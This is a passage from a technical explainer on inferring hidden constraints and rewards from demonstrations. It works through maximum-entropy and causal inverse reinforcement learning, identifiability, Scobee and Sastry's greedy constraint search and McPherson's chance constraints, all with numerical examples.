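In the 2008 formula, the accident contributes only 0.0000045 to the weight of 2.446. Among the trajectories in which the worker takes the risk, the accident therefore has a probability of about one in 540,000, when the true figure is one in ten. Gleave and Toyer explain that the formula treats the actor as able to secure the good outcome by accepting a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability. Here the penalty is only 0.105, so the formula values the risky action at 0.895.

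Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe a similar error on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the actor off course. A model based on ordinary maximum entropy discounts the possibility of slipping, so it doesn't predict that the actor will correct course after a slip.

An observer using the 2008 formula can mistake ordinary caution for a hidden rule. Suppose the observer knows all the rewards, assigns a prior probability of 10 per cent to a rule against the risky action, and sees the worker choose the safe action three times. Without a rule, the 2008 formula gives each safe choice a probability of 29 per cent, and three in a row 2.4 per cent. The causal model gives three in a row 14.5 per cent. The table shows the resulting probability of a rule when the penalty for an accident is 10 and when it is 100.

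| Reward for an accident | Risky action, 2008 formula | Risky action, causal model | Rule after three safe choices, 2008 formula | Rule after three safe choices, causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 71% | 47.5% | 82% | 43% |
| −100 | 71% | 0.01% | 82% | 10% |

With the worse accident, almost anyone would choose the safe action, so the three choices are no evidence of a rule and the causal model leaves the probability of a rule at 10 per cent. The 2008 formula still gives 82 per cent. Its prediction of the worker's choice hardly changes as the accident gets worse, because the exponential of a large negative number is always close to zero. Assuming a more rational worker makes the prediction worse. With β = 5 and a penalty of 10 for the accident, the formula predicts the risky action 99.3 per cent of the time.

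An observer who tries to learn a penalty instead of a ban makes the same error. Suppose workers take the risky action 47.5 per cent of the time. The 2008 formula matches that figure only if the risky action carries an extra penalty of about 1, so the observer infers a penalty that the workers do not feel.

The causal model uses only averages, so it treats a certain loss of 0.1 the same as a gamble that loses 0.1 on average. Someone who dislikes gambles for their own sake would choose the safe action more often than the model predicts, and an observer could again mistake this for a rule.

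### The same equations in economics

Economists arrived at nearly the same equations by assuming that people always choose the best option. Their *dynamic discrete choice* models describe people who repeatedly choose from a finite list of actions. One such model predicted how lower taxes on new cars would affect Danish drivers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this literature with inverse reinforcement learning and calls the two approaches nearly isomorphic.

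In the economic version, each action has a reward r(s,a) that the observer can model, plus a random amount ε(a) that only the actor knows. For example, the walker may have spotted a colleague by the window, which makes the detour more attractive today. The actor takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/σ), where σ = 1/β measures the spread of the random amounts. The average value of the best option is σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ), which is the soft maximum. V therefore rises with the number of actions, just as the best of ten random draws tends to be higher than the best of two.

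Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer this interpretation for drivers, who do not pick roads at random. They applied their model to cars that passed 272 roadside sensors in Fortaleza, Brazil, and proved that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of it. Rawat and Rust also doubt that people care about the entropy of their own choices, and attribute the apparent randomness to the observer's ignorance.

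The economic version makes it easier to see that the model assumes the unseen amounts are independent from one decision to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience. If the walker has a lasting private reason to avoid the middle of the room, such as a cold draught, three detours have one cause and provide no more evidence than a single detour. In the opening example, this would lower the probability of a ban from 93 to 36 per cent.

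### What behaviour can identify

The economic literature also makes clear which rewards an observer can recover, even from unlimited data. With β = 1, the policy formula gives

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′).

Behaviour therefore reveals the differences between the Q values in a state but not their level. This is why the floor example has 21 free numbers, one for each tile.

The missing levels matter because Q combines the reward for an action with the value of what comes afterwards. Take the map with a direct road from A to B, which has a reward of −2, and a road from A to junction C, which has a reward of −1. Suppose each of the two roads from C to B now has a reward of −5. The soft backup predicts that only 3.5 per cent of drivers will head for C. The road to C has a higher reward than the direct road, but drivers avoid it because of the roads beyond it.

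An observer who doesn't know these costs could give every action a reward equal to the logarithm of its observed probability. Rawat and Rust point out that this always fits the behaviour perfectly. The road to C then has a reward of −3.34 instead of −1. If a new bridge later connects that road straight to B at no extra cost, the new route will have a cost of 1 and the direct road a cost of 2, and 73 per cent of drivers will take the new route. The observer's reward still predicts that 3.5 per cent will take it. An observer who interpreted the low reward as a rule against that road would have misunderstood why drivers avoided it.

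More generally, a reward r and any reward of the form

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[h(s′)] − h(s)

produce the same policy, where h can be any function of the state that is zero at the goal. This is known as *potential shaping*. The log-probability reward is the case h = V. The predictions come apart when the transitions change, as with the bridge, but not when actions merely disappear. If one of the roads from C to B closes, both rewards still lead to the same new predictions. This is good news for an observer who wants to test bans on actions in a familiar environment, because this ambiguity in the reward doesn't affect the comparison.

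To recover a unique reward, economists usually fix the scale by setting σ to 1 and assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, called an *anchor action*. In the road example, suppose the observer knows that the direct road has a reward of −2 and that one of the roads from C has a reward of −5. The soft value of C is then −5 + log 2 = −4.31. The observed choices imply that Q for the road to C is −5.31, and subtracting the soft value of C gives that road's correct reward of −1. If the observer wrongly assumes that the road from C has a reward of 0, the same calculation gives the road to C a reward of −6. The model still fits the drivers' choices perfectly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data.

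A nominal reward plays a similar role when an observer infers constraints, by fixing the level and scale that behaviour does not determine. But if the nominal reward is wrong, for instance because it omits a hill on one of the roads, the inferred constraint may reflect the drivers' dislike of the hill.

### Mistaken beliefs

The average in Q(s,a) should use the probabilities the actor believes, since these guide the actor's choices. Observers usually can't see these beliefs, so they assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the actor's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that methods that learn from observed transitions without an explicit model also make this assumption.

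Suppose the worker in the earlier example thinks the risky action goes wrong half the time, when the true probability is 10 per cent. The worker's Q for the risky action is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, so the worker takes it only 1.1 per cent of the time. An observer who uses the true probability calculates a Q of −0.1 and needs an extra penalty of 4.4 to explain the behaviour. After 20 safe choices in a row, an observer who started with a 10 per cent prior would be more than 99.99 per cent sure of a rule that doesn't exist. Conversely, if a rule forbids an action only when it is dangerous, a worker who knows the rule but wrongly thinks the action is safe today will take it, which makes the rule look false.

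More recordings of the same worker would correct this error only slowly. The worker takes the risky action about once in 90 choices, which someone under a ban would never do, so a few hundred recordings would probably include a choice that rules out the ban. But no number of recordings could distinguish the mistaken belief from a penalty of 4.4, because both predict exactly the same choices. The observer needs outside knowledge of either the reward or the beliefs to tell them apart. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the reward was fairly clear, since a server wants to win the game. The researchers could therefore infer the servers' beliefs about how serve direction affects their chances.

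### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Even people with correct beliefs may not choose as the soft backup describes. A common alternative is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, which works like the junction-by-junction model in the taxi study and computes Q as if all later choices will be perfect.

The two models can differ on which action is more probable. Suppose a path forks. The left branch leads to a choice between +0.1 and −10, and the right branch leads to a choice between two actions that both earn 0. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives the left branch a probability of 52.5 per cent because its best outcome is slightly better. The causal model gives the right branch 64 per cent. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the causal model may be more realistic here because people with limited abilities probably avoid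 plans in which a mistake would have serious consequences. But if the demonstrator follows the causal model and the observer uses the Boltzmann model, the observer will infer a nonexistent penalty of about 0.69 on the left branch.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies which errors of this kind still let an observer recover a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The only such error is a wrong β for an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, and there are none for an observer who assumes perfect choices. Recovering the correct ranking despite a wrong β requires being able to rescale the reward. An observer who infers a rule with a fixed nominal reward can't do this, which is why the value of β made such a difference to the walker's detour.

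In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derived exact conditions under which the error in the inferred reward stays below a given threshold. They concluded that very mild errors in the demonstrator model can lead to very large errors in the reward, but they did not measure how often this happens with real people. Choosing among a few candidate rules is also easier than recovering a whole reward, because a small error changes the answer only if the candidates are close. In the risky-action example, though, replacing one formula with another was enough to change the more probable answer from "no rule" to a rule.

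Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) raise a more basic objection in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They consider an observer who knows neither the reward nor how the person turns rewards into actions. A person who walks round the patch may dislike it and choose well, love it and always choose the worst action available, or want nothing and walk that way out of habit. All three accounts fit every possible recording of the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help, because absurd accounts can be about as simple as any that fit. The observer has to assume something about the person that the behaviour can't confirm.

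The usual reply is to make such assumptions and test them where the goal is known, much as the researchers did with the tennis players. An observer interested in the dark patch could first record the same people in a room known to have no rules, and estimate from their detours how carefully they choose. This works only if they plan in the same way in both rooms. Steinhardt and Evans add that other parts of the problem besides the demonstrator model can be wrong, and that records of each person often cover only a short time. A week of detours, for example, would not show whether people were avoiding fresh varnish or obeying a permanent ban.

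## Inferring an obstacle from how people walk

An observer can learn how people choose their routes by first watching them where no rule applies. Scobee and Sastry did this in a 2019 paper, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2020. They fitted a reward to recordings of people crossing an empty floor. With that reward known, they only had to infer which parts of the floor were off limits, using the walks of 16 volunteers who went around an obstacle.

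Their method can also infer bans on actions and features. A ban on a state excludes every action taken there, a ban on an action excludes it everywhere, and a ban on a feature excludes every combination of state and action that produces the feature. Scobee and Sastry call these single bans "minimal constraints" and combine them to build larger rules. To impose a rule on the model, the program deletes the excluded actions. If this leaves a state with no actions, the program also deletes every action that leads to that state, and repeats this until no dead ends remain.

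### Removing the alternatives

Suppose there are N recorded walks and all of them obey a candidate constraint C. Under the maximum-entropy model, their joint probability is

P(D|C) = (1 / Z(C)ᴺ) Π exp(R(ξ)),

where D is the set of recorded walks, R(ξ) is the total reward of walk ξ, and the product runs over the recorded walks. If any of them breaks C, the probability is zero.

A ban doesn't change the reward of a walk that complies with it, so the product is the same for every constraint that the demonstrations obey. The candidates differ only in Z(C), the sum of exponentiated rewards over the walks that C still allows. Let m be the probability, before C is added to the model, of a walk that breaks C. Deleting those walks leaves

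Z(C) = (1 − m) Z,

so the log-likelihood rises by −ln(1 − m) per demonstration. A ban that removes 1 per cent of the probability adds 0.01, one that removes half adds 0.69, and one that removes 90 per cent adds 2.30. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration. This derivation assumes that each action has only one outcome, an assumption that McPherson and colleagues later dropped while keeping the same search procedure.

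Suppose there are only three possible walks on the floor with the dark patch: straight across for a reward of −6, or along the top or bottom row for −8. The straight walk then has a probability of 78.7 per cent and each detour 10.7 per cent. If every recorded walk followed the top row, the candidates score as follows.

| Off limits | Probability removed | Log-likelihood gained per walk |
|---|---|---|
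| Bottom row | 10.7% | 0.11 |
| Patch | 78.7% | 1.55 |
| Patch and bottom row | 89.3% | 2.24 |

After three walks, the record is about 103 times as probable under the ban on the patch as under no rule. It is even more probable under the ban on both areas, which is an example of the method's bias towards broader bans.

### Why the strictest rule scores highest

Adding a ban can never lower the likelihood as long as the demonstrations obey it. If the hypothesis set contains every combination of states and actions, the rule that forbids everything the demonstrators did not do therefore scores highest. A robot that obeyed this rule could only reuse moves from the recordings. More demonstrations would shrink the forbidden set, but the same rule would still score highest.

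Scobee and Sastry discuss three ways to avoid this result. In one, someone who knows the setting restricts the candidates to a library of plausible rules. They cite earlier work that built such a library by calculating which states a system could not safely recover from. This approach works well if the true rule is in the library, but it can't find a rule outside it.

Another remedy is to subtract a penalty for the size of the rule. Liu and colleagues write the resulting score as log m − α|C|, where |C| is the number of forbidden items and α is the penalty for each. Log m differs from the log-likelihood gain, and the difference matters once there is a penalty. In the floor example, adding the bottom row to the ban on the patch raises log m by only 0.13, but it raises the log-likelihood by 0.69 per walk. A penalty large enough to block the wider ban under Liu and colleagues' formula might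 therefore be too small if the score used the log-likelihood instead.

The penalty also leaves a very long list of combinations to search. The simulated grid in Scobee and Sastry's paper has 81 cells, eight actions and three features, which makes 92 single bans and about 5 × 10²⁷ combinations. Rather than search them all, they add one ban at a time. Their program finds the ban that removes the most probability, adds it to the model, recalculates the probabilities of the remaining walks and repeats. This is a greedy search, which takes the best next step without considering later ones.

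The order in which bans are added can change a candidate's score a good deal. On the floor, banning the bottom row first adds 0.11. Once the patch is banned, the bottom row accounts for half the remaining probability, so banning it adds 0.69.

### Scoring every ban in one pass

To score a ban, the program needs the proportion of walks that would break it at least once. The forward pass of the taxi model instead calculates the average number of times a walk uses each state or feature. If half of all walks cross a tile twice and the other half avoid it, the average is one crossing per walk, but a ban on the tile removes only half the probability.

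Scobee and Sastry modified the forward pass to count each walk once. At every time step, the program stores the probability that the walker is in each state and, for every candidate ban, how much of that probability comes from walks that have already broken the ban. Suppose the walker is on a wet tile with probability 0.30, and 0.10 of this comes from walks that have already touched a wet area. The program adds only the other 0.20 to the total for "wet". It then carries both stored probabilities forward to the next states in proportion to the probability of each action.

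Summing over all states at the end of the time limit gives m for every state, action and feature at once. The program discards any candidate that appears in a demonstration and selects the remaining one with the largest m. After each selection it must also repeat the backward pass, because walkers who can no longer use one route become more likely to take the others.

Scobee and Sastry present this common scale as an advantage because it makes bans on states, actions and features directly comparable. But a feature may cover many cells, and a broad ban tends to remove more probability than a narrow one. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) recommends candidate regions of equal size because a larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's imperfect choices.

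### When to stop

Left to run, the greedy search would eventually forbid everything unobserved too. Scobee and Sastry stop it with a threshold on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(ξ) log (P(ξ) / Q(ξ)).

P is the distribution of the recorded walks and Q is the model's distribution. The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and grows when the model gives a low probability to walks that people often took. The search ends when no remaining ban would lower the divergence by more than the threshold.

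Adding a ban changes only Q, so the divergence falls by exactly −ln(1 − m), which is the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, the program therefore accepts a ban if it removes more than 9.5 per cent of the probability that the earlier bans have left.

They preferred this rule to a threshold on the total likelihood because the total depends on the number of demonstrations. But the number of demonstrations ought to matter. Suppose a harmless tile lies on 9.5 per cent of walks, which puts it at the threshold of 0.1, and the model is otherwise correct. The chance that N independent walks all miss it is exp(−0.1N), which is 37 per cent for ten walks and less than 0.005 per cent for a hundred. That threshold is therefore risky with ten demonstrations and quite safe with a hundred. With a threshold of 0.01, a hundred walks give only as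 much protection as ten do with a threshold of 0.1.

Stocking and colleagues offer a way to bring the number of demonstrations back in. If p is the prior probability that the selected ban is real, its probability after N compliant demonstrations is

p / (p + (1 − m)ᴺ (1 − p)).

(Their printed version has a minus sign in the denominator where the derivation requires a plus.) The opening example used this calculation with m = 0.8, and three detours raised the probability of a ban from 10 to 93 per cent. For the borderline tile, with the same prior, the probability is only 23 per cent after ten walks and 99.96 per cent after a hundred.

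The formula assumes that there is at most one constraint and that the search has found it if it exists. It therefore overstates the evidence for a constraint when the program has picked the best of many candidates, since at least one of a hundred harmless tiles is much more likely to go unvisited than a single tile named in advance. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar) instead infers a probability distribution over constraints, which also shows how uncertain each one is.

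### A guarantee about probability

The greedy search may miss the best combination, but it can't miss by an arbitrary amount. Scobee and Sastry show that after i steps, the selected bans remove at least

1 − ((i − 1) / i)ⁱ

of the probability that the best set of i bans would remove. The guarantee is 100 per cent for one ban, 75 per cent for two and 70 per cent for three, and it approaches 63 per cent as the number grows.

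The proof uses a result about covering problems. At any step, adding all i bans from the best set would close the gap in coverage between the greedy set and the best set. At least one of those bans must close 1/i of the gap or more, and the greedy search picks a ban that does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most (i − 1)/i of the gap, so i steps leave at most ((i − 1)/i)^i of the original gap.

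This guarantee covers how much probability the bans remove, not whether they are the right bans. For example, suppose a building has two storerooms that are off limits. Without a rule, 30 per cent of walks would cut through one storeroom and another 30 per cent through the other. These include the 16 per cent of all walks that would reach each storeroom by a service corridor, which leads nowhere else. The greedy search bans the corridor first, because 32 per cent of walks use it, and then one storeroom. Together these bans remove 46 per cent of walks, which is 77 per cent of what the two correct bans would have removed, so the guarantee holds even though the search banned the corridor instead of the second storeroom.

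With the usual threshold, the search then adds the other storeroom and ends with three bans, one of which is false. More recordings would not reveal the mistake, because anyone who obeys the real rules and is just passing through has no reason to enter the corridor.

The percentage also does not apply to the gain in log-likelihood. If the best pair of bans removes 99 per cent of the probability, it adds 4.61 to the log-likelihood per demonstration, while a pair that removes three quarters as much adds only 1.36.

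### The simulated grid

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid, with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The simulated walker could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and lost reward in proportion to the distance travelled. Some cells produced a "green" or "blue" feature. The real environment had forbidden cells, forbidden actions and a forbidden feature, none of which were given to the program.

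From 100 demonstrations, with a threshold of 0.1, the program banned a feature, then an action, then four cells. All six bans were correct. *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020), a doctoral dissertation that describes the experiments more fully, shows the same sequence. One would expect this order, from broad bans to narrow ones, if broad candidates have an initial advantage.

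The program did not find every real constraint. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that a walker heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make even without the ban.

The researchers then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging the results over ten sets of walks for each combination. A larger share of the bans were false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the recorded walks closely even though many of its bans were false. A close fit therefore doesn't show that the inferred rules are right, and with few demonstrations it may be a sign that some are wrong.

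The simulated walkers' routes were samples from the maximum-entropy distribution itself. The experiment therefore shows that the search works when its model of the demonstrator is exactly right, but not how well it works on routes taken by real people.

### Sixteen volunteers

For the test with people, Scobee and Sastry divided a real floor into cells one foot square. People walked from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with an obstacle between the two points. The researchers considered only bans on cells, since they gave the program no other features and assumed people could move freely in any direction.

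The program found the central obstacle. It marked several of the cells the obstacle covered but missed others, and it marked three cells outside the obstacle.

The program leaves some obstacle cells unmarked because, once it has forbidden the others, few of the remaining walks pass through them. Banning them as well would remove too little probability to reach the threshold. Scobee and Sastry point out that the selected bans already make every obstacle cell an unlikely place to walk. That is enough for predicting these walkers, but a robot that treated the unmarked cells as safe could still run into the obstacle, particularly if it approached from another direction.

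Scobee's dissertation compares the model's predictions under the inferred bans, including the three false cells, with its predictions under the true outline of the obstacle. The inferred bans gave predictions closer to the volunteers' walks, because they moved more of the predicted walks to the left of the obstacle, where people tended to go. Scobee concludes that the algorithm was maximising the likelihood as intended and that something outside the model may have influenced how people walked.

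That seems right, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the result as a safety rule. The program used a reward learned from an empty floor and could change its predictions only by forbidding cells. If people favoured one side for any reason, such as the position of a door or the habit of following the person before them, the program had to represent that preference as a ban. The learned reward didn't help, because an empty floor has no obstacle to pass on the left or the right.

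An observer could also respond to an unexpected detour by trusting its model of the person less. The four researchers whom Scobee and Sastry thank for sharing data all worked on a robot that did this. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small flying robot that shares a room with a walking person. In one scenario, the person changes course to avoid a coffee spill the robot doesn't know about. The robot keeps a running estimate of β, the rationality parameter, and lowers it when the person departs from the predicted path. Its predictions then spread over a wider area, and it keeps farther from the person.

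The robot never learns where the spill is, but it also doesn't wrongly mark tiles as forbidden. Its approach makes sense after a single surprising detour, which could have many causes. Repeated detours by different people are better evidence of something on the floor, though a shared habit could produce the same pattern.

Stocking and colleagues adapted the constraint search to continuous movement, partly in the hope of identifying which joint positions patients with back pain avoid. They divided the possible angles and speeds of a simulated pendulum into 100 equal regions, one of which was off limits. With a suitable time step, the program ranked the true region among its top five after nine demonstrations. That is a good result from so few demonstrations, but someone would still have to choose among the five. With patients, the method would identify what they avoid, but not whether the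 cause was pain, stiffness or a doctor's instructions.

### Rules nobody is tempted to break

The missed diagonal move in the simulated grid illustrates a general limit. If hardly anyone would do something even without a rule against it, then m and −ln(1 − m) are both close to zero. The observer would expect to see nobody do it whether or not the rule exists.

More recordings help very little. Suppose one walk in a thousand would enter a certain area if it were allowed. Under Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule, no number of demonstrations can establish a ban on this area alone, because the gain per demonstration stays at 0.001, below the threshold of 0.1. Stocking and colleagues' formula lets evidence accumulate, but with a prior of 10 per cent, it takes about 4,400 compliant walks to make the ban 90 per cent probable. This also assumes that the figure of one in a thousand is accurate.

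This is a problem for safety because some of the most important prohibitions concern things people seldom have any reason to do. Commuters' routes, for example, would look the same if the law allowed driving off a pier. The method is most informative about rules that stop demonstrators from doing something they would otherwise prefer.

The limit remains even if the demonstrators always choose the best route. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) proved in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that an observer can be certain only about an outer shell of a forbidden region, no thicker than the longest single step the demonstrator can take. To prove that a point is off limits, the observer needs a route that is better than the demonstrated one and would have been safe except for that point. A route that goes deeper into the region must pass through other forbidden points, so the observer can't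 tell which of them ruled it out.

Their example is a U-shaped forbidden area on a five-by-five grid, which has about 33.5 million possible sets of forbidden cells. Knowing that the cells on four demonstrated routes are safe reduces the number to 256, and knowing that every route that scores better than a demonstrated one must enter a forbidden cell reduces it to three. These three sets differ only in which of two cells they include, and each includes at least one. No choice of start and goal can show which set is correct, because every better-scoring route that enters one of the two cells also enters another cell that might be the forbidden one.

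A likelihood ranking would still produce an answer, but that answer would depend mostly on how the method searches. Comparing the three sets directly would favour the one that forbids both cells, because it removes the most walks. A greedy search might ban one cell and then stop, because too little probability would remain to justify banning the other.

When different tasks could distinguish between the candidates, the observer may learn more by asking for particular demonstrations than by collecting more of the same. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that samples possible versions of the unknown constraint and uses them to generate informative demonstrations. An observer unsure about the bottom row could block the top row with a table and ask the person to walk to the desk again. If the person takes the bottom row, that one walk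 shows it is allowed. Staying at the door would be much stronger evidence of a ban than another week of walks along the top row.

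## Ranking constraints when actions can slip

The volunteers who walked around the obstacle could step where they intended, but someone walking on ice can choose every step carefully and still end up in the place they were trying to avoid. McPherson and colleagues extended the ranking of constraints to such cases. They replaced Scobee and Sastry's distribution over paths, which is unreliable when outcomes are random, with the causal model of choices.

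Suppose a person crosses an icy yard from a door to a gate. They set off to the left or the right, but one time in ten they slide to the other side. The left side has a pond. Walking close to it has a reward of −1 and a 30 per cent chance of sliding in, while keeping away has a reward of −2 and a 5 per cent chance. The right side has one path, with a reward of −2 and no pond. For simplicity, setting off has a reward of 0, the trip ends at the gate or in the pond with no further reward, and β is 1.

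Nobody in this yard can guarantee that they will never enter the pond. A strict ban on entering it would rule out both ways of walking on the left, and because either choice at the door can lead to the left, the person couldn't set off at all. On a grid where every move can slip to any neighbouring cell, a strict ban on one cell would rule out every move from the cells around it, then every move from the cells around those, until no legal move remained.

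McPherson and colleagues therefore use a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of entering a forbidden state x:

P(next state = x | state, action) ≤ ψ(x).

With ψ = 0 this is a hard constraint, and with ψ = 1 it has no effect. If ψ is 10 per cent for the pond, the person may walk at a distance from it but not close to it. Bans on actions need no such allowance, because people control which action they choose even if they don't control where it leads.

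The limit applies to each step separately. Someone who takes ten steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of sliding into the water, has a 40 per cent chance of ending up in it. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) limits the probability of a violation over the whole trajectory. This is closer to what most people want from a safety rule, but it is harder to compute because the best action may depend on the whole history, not just the present state. With a limit per step, a program can check each action in each state once and delete those that exceed the limit.

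### The ratio F

Let V₀(s) be the soft value of state s under the constraints found so far, and V₊(s) its value after the program adds a candidate. McPherson and colleagues score the candidate by

F(s) = exp(V₊(s) − V₀(s)).

A new ban can only remove actions, so V₊ never exceeds V₀, and F lies between 0 and 1. If F is 1, the ban does not affect someone starting from s.

The program could compute V₊ and V₀ separately, but it can also compute F directly, working backwards from the end of the task, where F is 1. By definition, exp V₊(s) is the sum of exp(r(s,a) + E[V₊(s′)]) over the actions that the candidate still allows. Replacing V₊(s′) with V₀(s′) + log F(s′) turns each term into

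exp(Q₀(s,a)) × exp(E[log F(s′)]).

Dividing by exp V₀(s) turns the first factor into π₀(a|s), the probability of the action before the new ban. The result is the recursion

F(s) = Σ π₀(a|s) exp(E[log F(s′)]),

where the sum runs only over actions that the candidate allows.

In the yard, without a ban, someone on the left keeps away from the pond with probability 0.269. Under a ban with ψ = 10 per cent this is their only option, so F is 0.269 on the left, and it is 1 on the right. At the door, the person sets off to the left with probability 0.741 and to the right with probability 0.259. The recursion gives

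F(door) = 0.741 × 0.269^0.9 + 0.259 × 0.269^0.1 = 0.454.

The exponents are the chances of ending up on the left after each choice.

One backward pass computes F for every candidate. Among the candidates that the demonstrations obey, the greedy search then adds the one with the lowest F at the starting state. For example, if every recorded walker set off to the left and then kept away from the pond, the demonstrations would obey both "never set off to the right" and the ban on the pond. The search would add the ban on the pond, because its F is lower than the other candidate's 0.741.

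McPherson and colleagues say that a new ban multiplies the likelihood of every compliant demonstration by 1/F. (Their printed equation has the new constraint's probability on both sides, but the right-hand side should have the old one.) This is exact if actions never slip but true only on average if they do, as the four kinds of compliant trip in the yard show.

| Choice at the door | Where the person ended up | Probability of the choices, no ban | Probability of the choices, ban | Ratio |
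|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left, kept away from pond | 0.199 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Left | Slid to the right | 0.741 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Right | Right | 0.259 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Right | Slid to the left, kept away from pond | 0.070 | 0.5 | 7.2 |

The average factor, 1/F, is 2.2. But a person who set off to the left and slid to the right is evidence against the ban, even though they obeyed it, because the left side is less attractive to someone who may not walk close to the pond. With a hundred trips, these differences will mostly cancel out. With three or four, they could change the ranking, so it would be safer to add up the exact probabilities. This takes little extra work because the backward pass already produces F for every state.

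For the same reason, F is not quite the probability that someone would comply by chance, although McPherson (2022) interprets it that way in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, a doctoral dissertation that revises the 2021 work. In the yard, a person who knows of no ban would comply 49.4 per cent of the time, while F is 45.4 per cent. Because the recursion averages log F over the possible next states, F is never above the true probability.

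McPherson and colleagues say that a pass takes on the order of |X|²(|X| + |A|) operations, where |X| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, the same as Scobee and Sastry's method. The dissertation adds a factor of |A|, which the loops in the program require. With that factor, a grid of 81 cells and eight actions needs about 4.7 million updates per time step, which is little work for a computer. Doubling the number of cells multiplies the number of updates by nearly eight. McPherson also points out that running an ordinary soft Bellman backup for each candidate takes about as many operations and is simpler to program.

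### Risk tolerance from the riskiest choice

The program also has to choose ψ for each candidate state. Lowering ψ can never raise F, because a lower ψ excludes at least as many actions as a higher one. McPherson and colleagues therefore choose the lowest ψ that allows every demonstration, which is the highest chance of entering the state that any demonstrator accepted.

They also set a floor so that every place has a legal action. For each place from which someone could slip into the forbidden state, the program finds the least risky action, and the floor is the highest of these risks. In the yard, the floor is 5 per cent because even the careful walk on the left carries that risk.

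If 200 recorded walkers all keep away from the pond, the estimate of ψ is 5 per cent. If one more walks close to it, the estimate jumps to 30 per cent, the constraint excludes nothing and F rises to 1. That one careless walker outweighs the other 200, and may also have misjudged the ice rather than knowingly accepted a 30 per cent risk. Further recordings can raise the estimate but never lower it.

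The estimate can also be too low. Any ψ from 5 per cent up to just under 30 per cent allows the same walks and gives the same F, so the recordings show only that the walkers' tolerance is in that range. The program reports the lowest value. If every recorded trip took the right-hand path, the program would still report 5 per cent, although the figure would then come entirely from the layout of the yard.

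McPherson argues that demonstrations are a good source for risk tolerances because people reason badly about explicit odds, while an expert's practised behaviour reflects long experience of them. This is plausible for a pilot or a racing driver who has felt the consequences of many small errors, but less so for rare accidents, which most experts have never had. McPherson and colleagues also suggest that *prospect theory*, which describes how people distort probabilities when they choose, might model human experts better than assuming they use the true probabilities.

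### A simulated grid with slips

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on a grid with moves in eight directions. Each move had a 10 per cent chance of slipping, which sent the walker in one of the other seven directions at random. The program received 100 simulated walks from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The simulated walkers chose their actions according to the same soft Bellman model that the program assumed, and the study included no human demonstrations.

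According to the paper's text, the program had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step. According to the figure caption, the fifth selection was correct, but the sixth was a false constraint on the edge of the area the walkers used, and the program missed real constraints outside that area. McPherson's dissertation supports the caption. The program did not find three real constraints in the upper half of the grid, because walkers heading along the bottom had little reason to go there anyway.

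The error was partly visible in the values of F. According to the dissertation, the first ban, on a cell directly between start and goal, had an F of 0.29, which added 1.24 to the log-likelihood per walk. A false ban had an F of 0.96 and added 0.04. Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1 would have rejected the false ban. Without a threshold, it could be accepted, because even this small gain makes 100 walks about 59 times as probable.

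The experiment did not test whether the method can infer risk tolerance, because it fixed the tolerance ψ at 25 per cent for both the real constraints and the candidates. Away from the walls, a walker on this grid enters a neighbouring cell with a probability of 90 per cent when aiming for it and 1.4 per cent when aiming elsewhere. Any ψ between those figures therefore rules out only deliberate steps into the cell. If the program had estimated ψ for a cell that nobody stepped into on purpose, it would have returned 1.4 per cent instead of 25. Testing whether it can infer risk tolerance would require actions with many different levels of risk.

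### From grids to continuous movement

Joints and cars move continuously rather than from cell to cell. To handle this, Stocking and colleagues returned to actions with a single outcome, so their two methods do not allow for slips. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) covers random outcomes in continuous spaces, but its method learns Q values that favour the demonstrated actions instead of ranking a list of candidate rules.

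The first method comes from the pendulum study. For each action in each cell of a grid of angles and speeds, the program starts the pendulum at the cell's centre, applies a constant force for a short time and records where the pendulum ends up. It also records every candidate region the pendulum crosses, so that a fast movement can't jump over a forbidden region. The main approximation is that all movements from a cell start at its centre.

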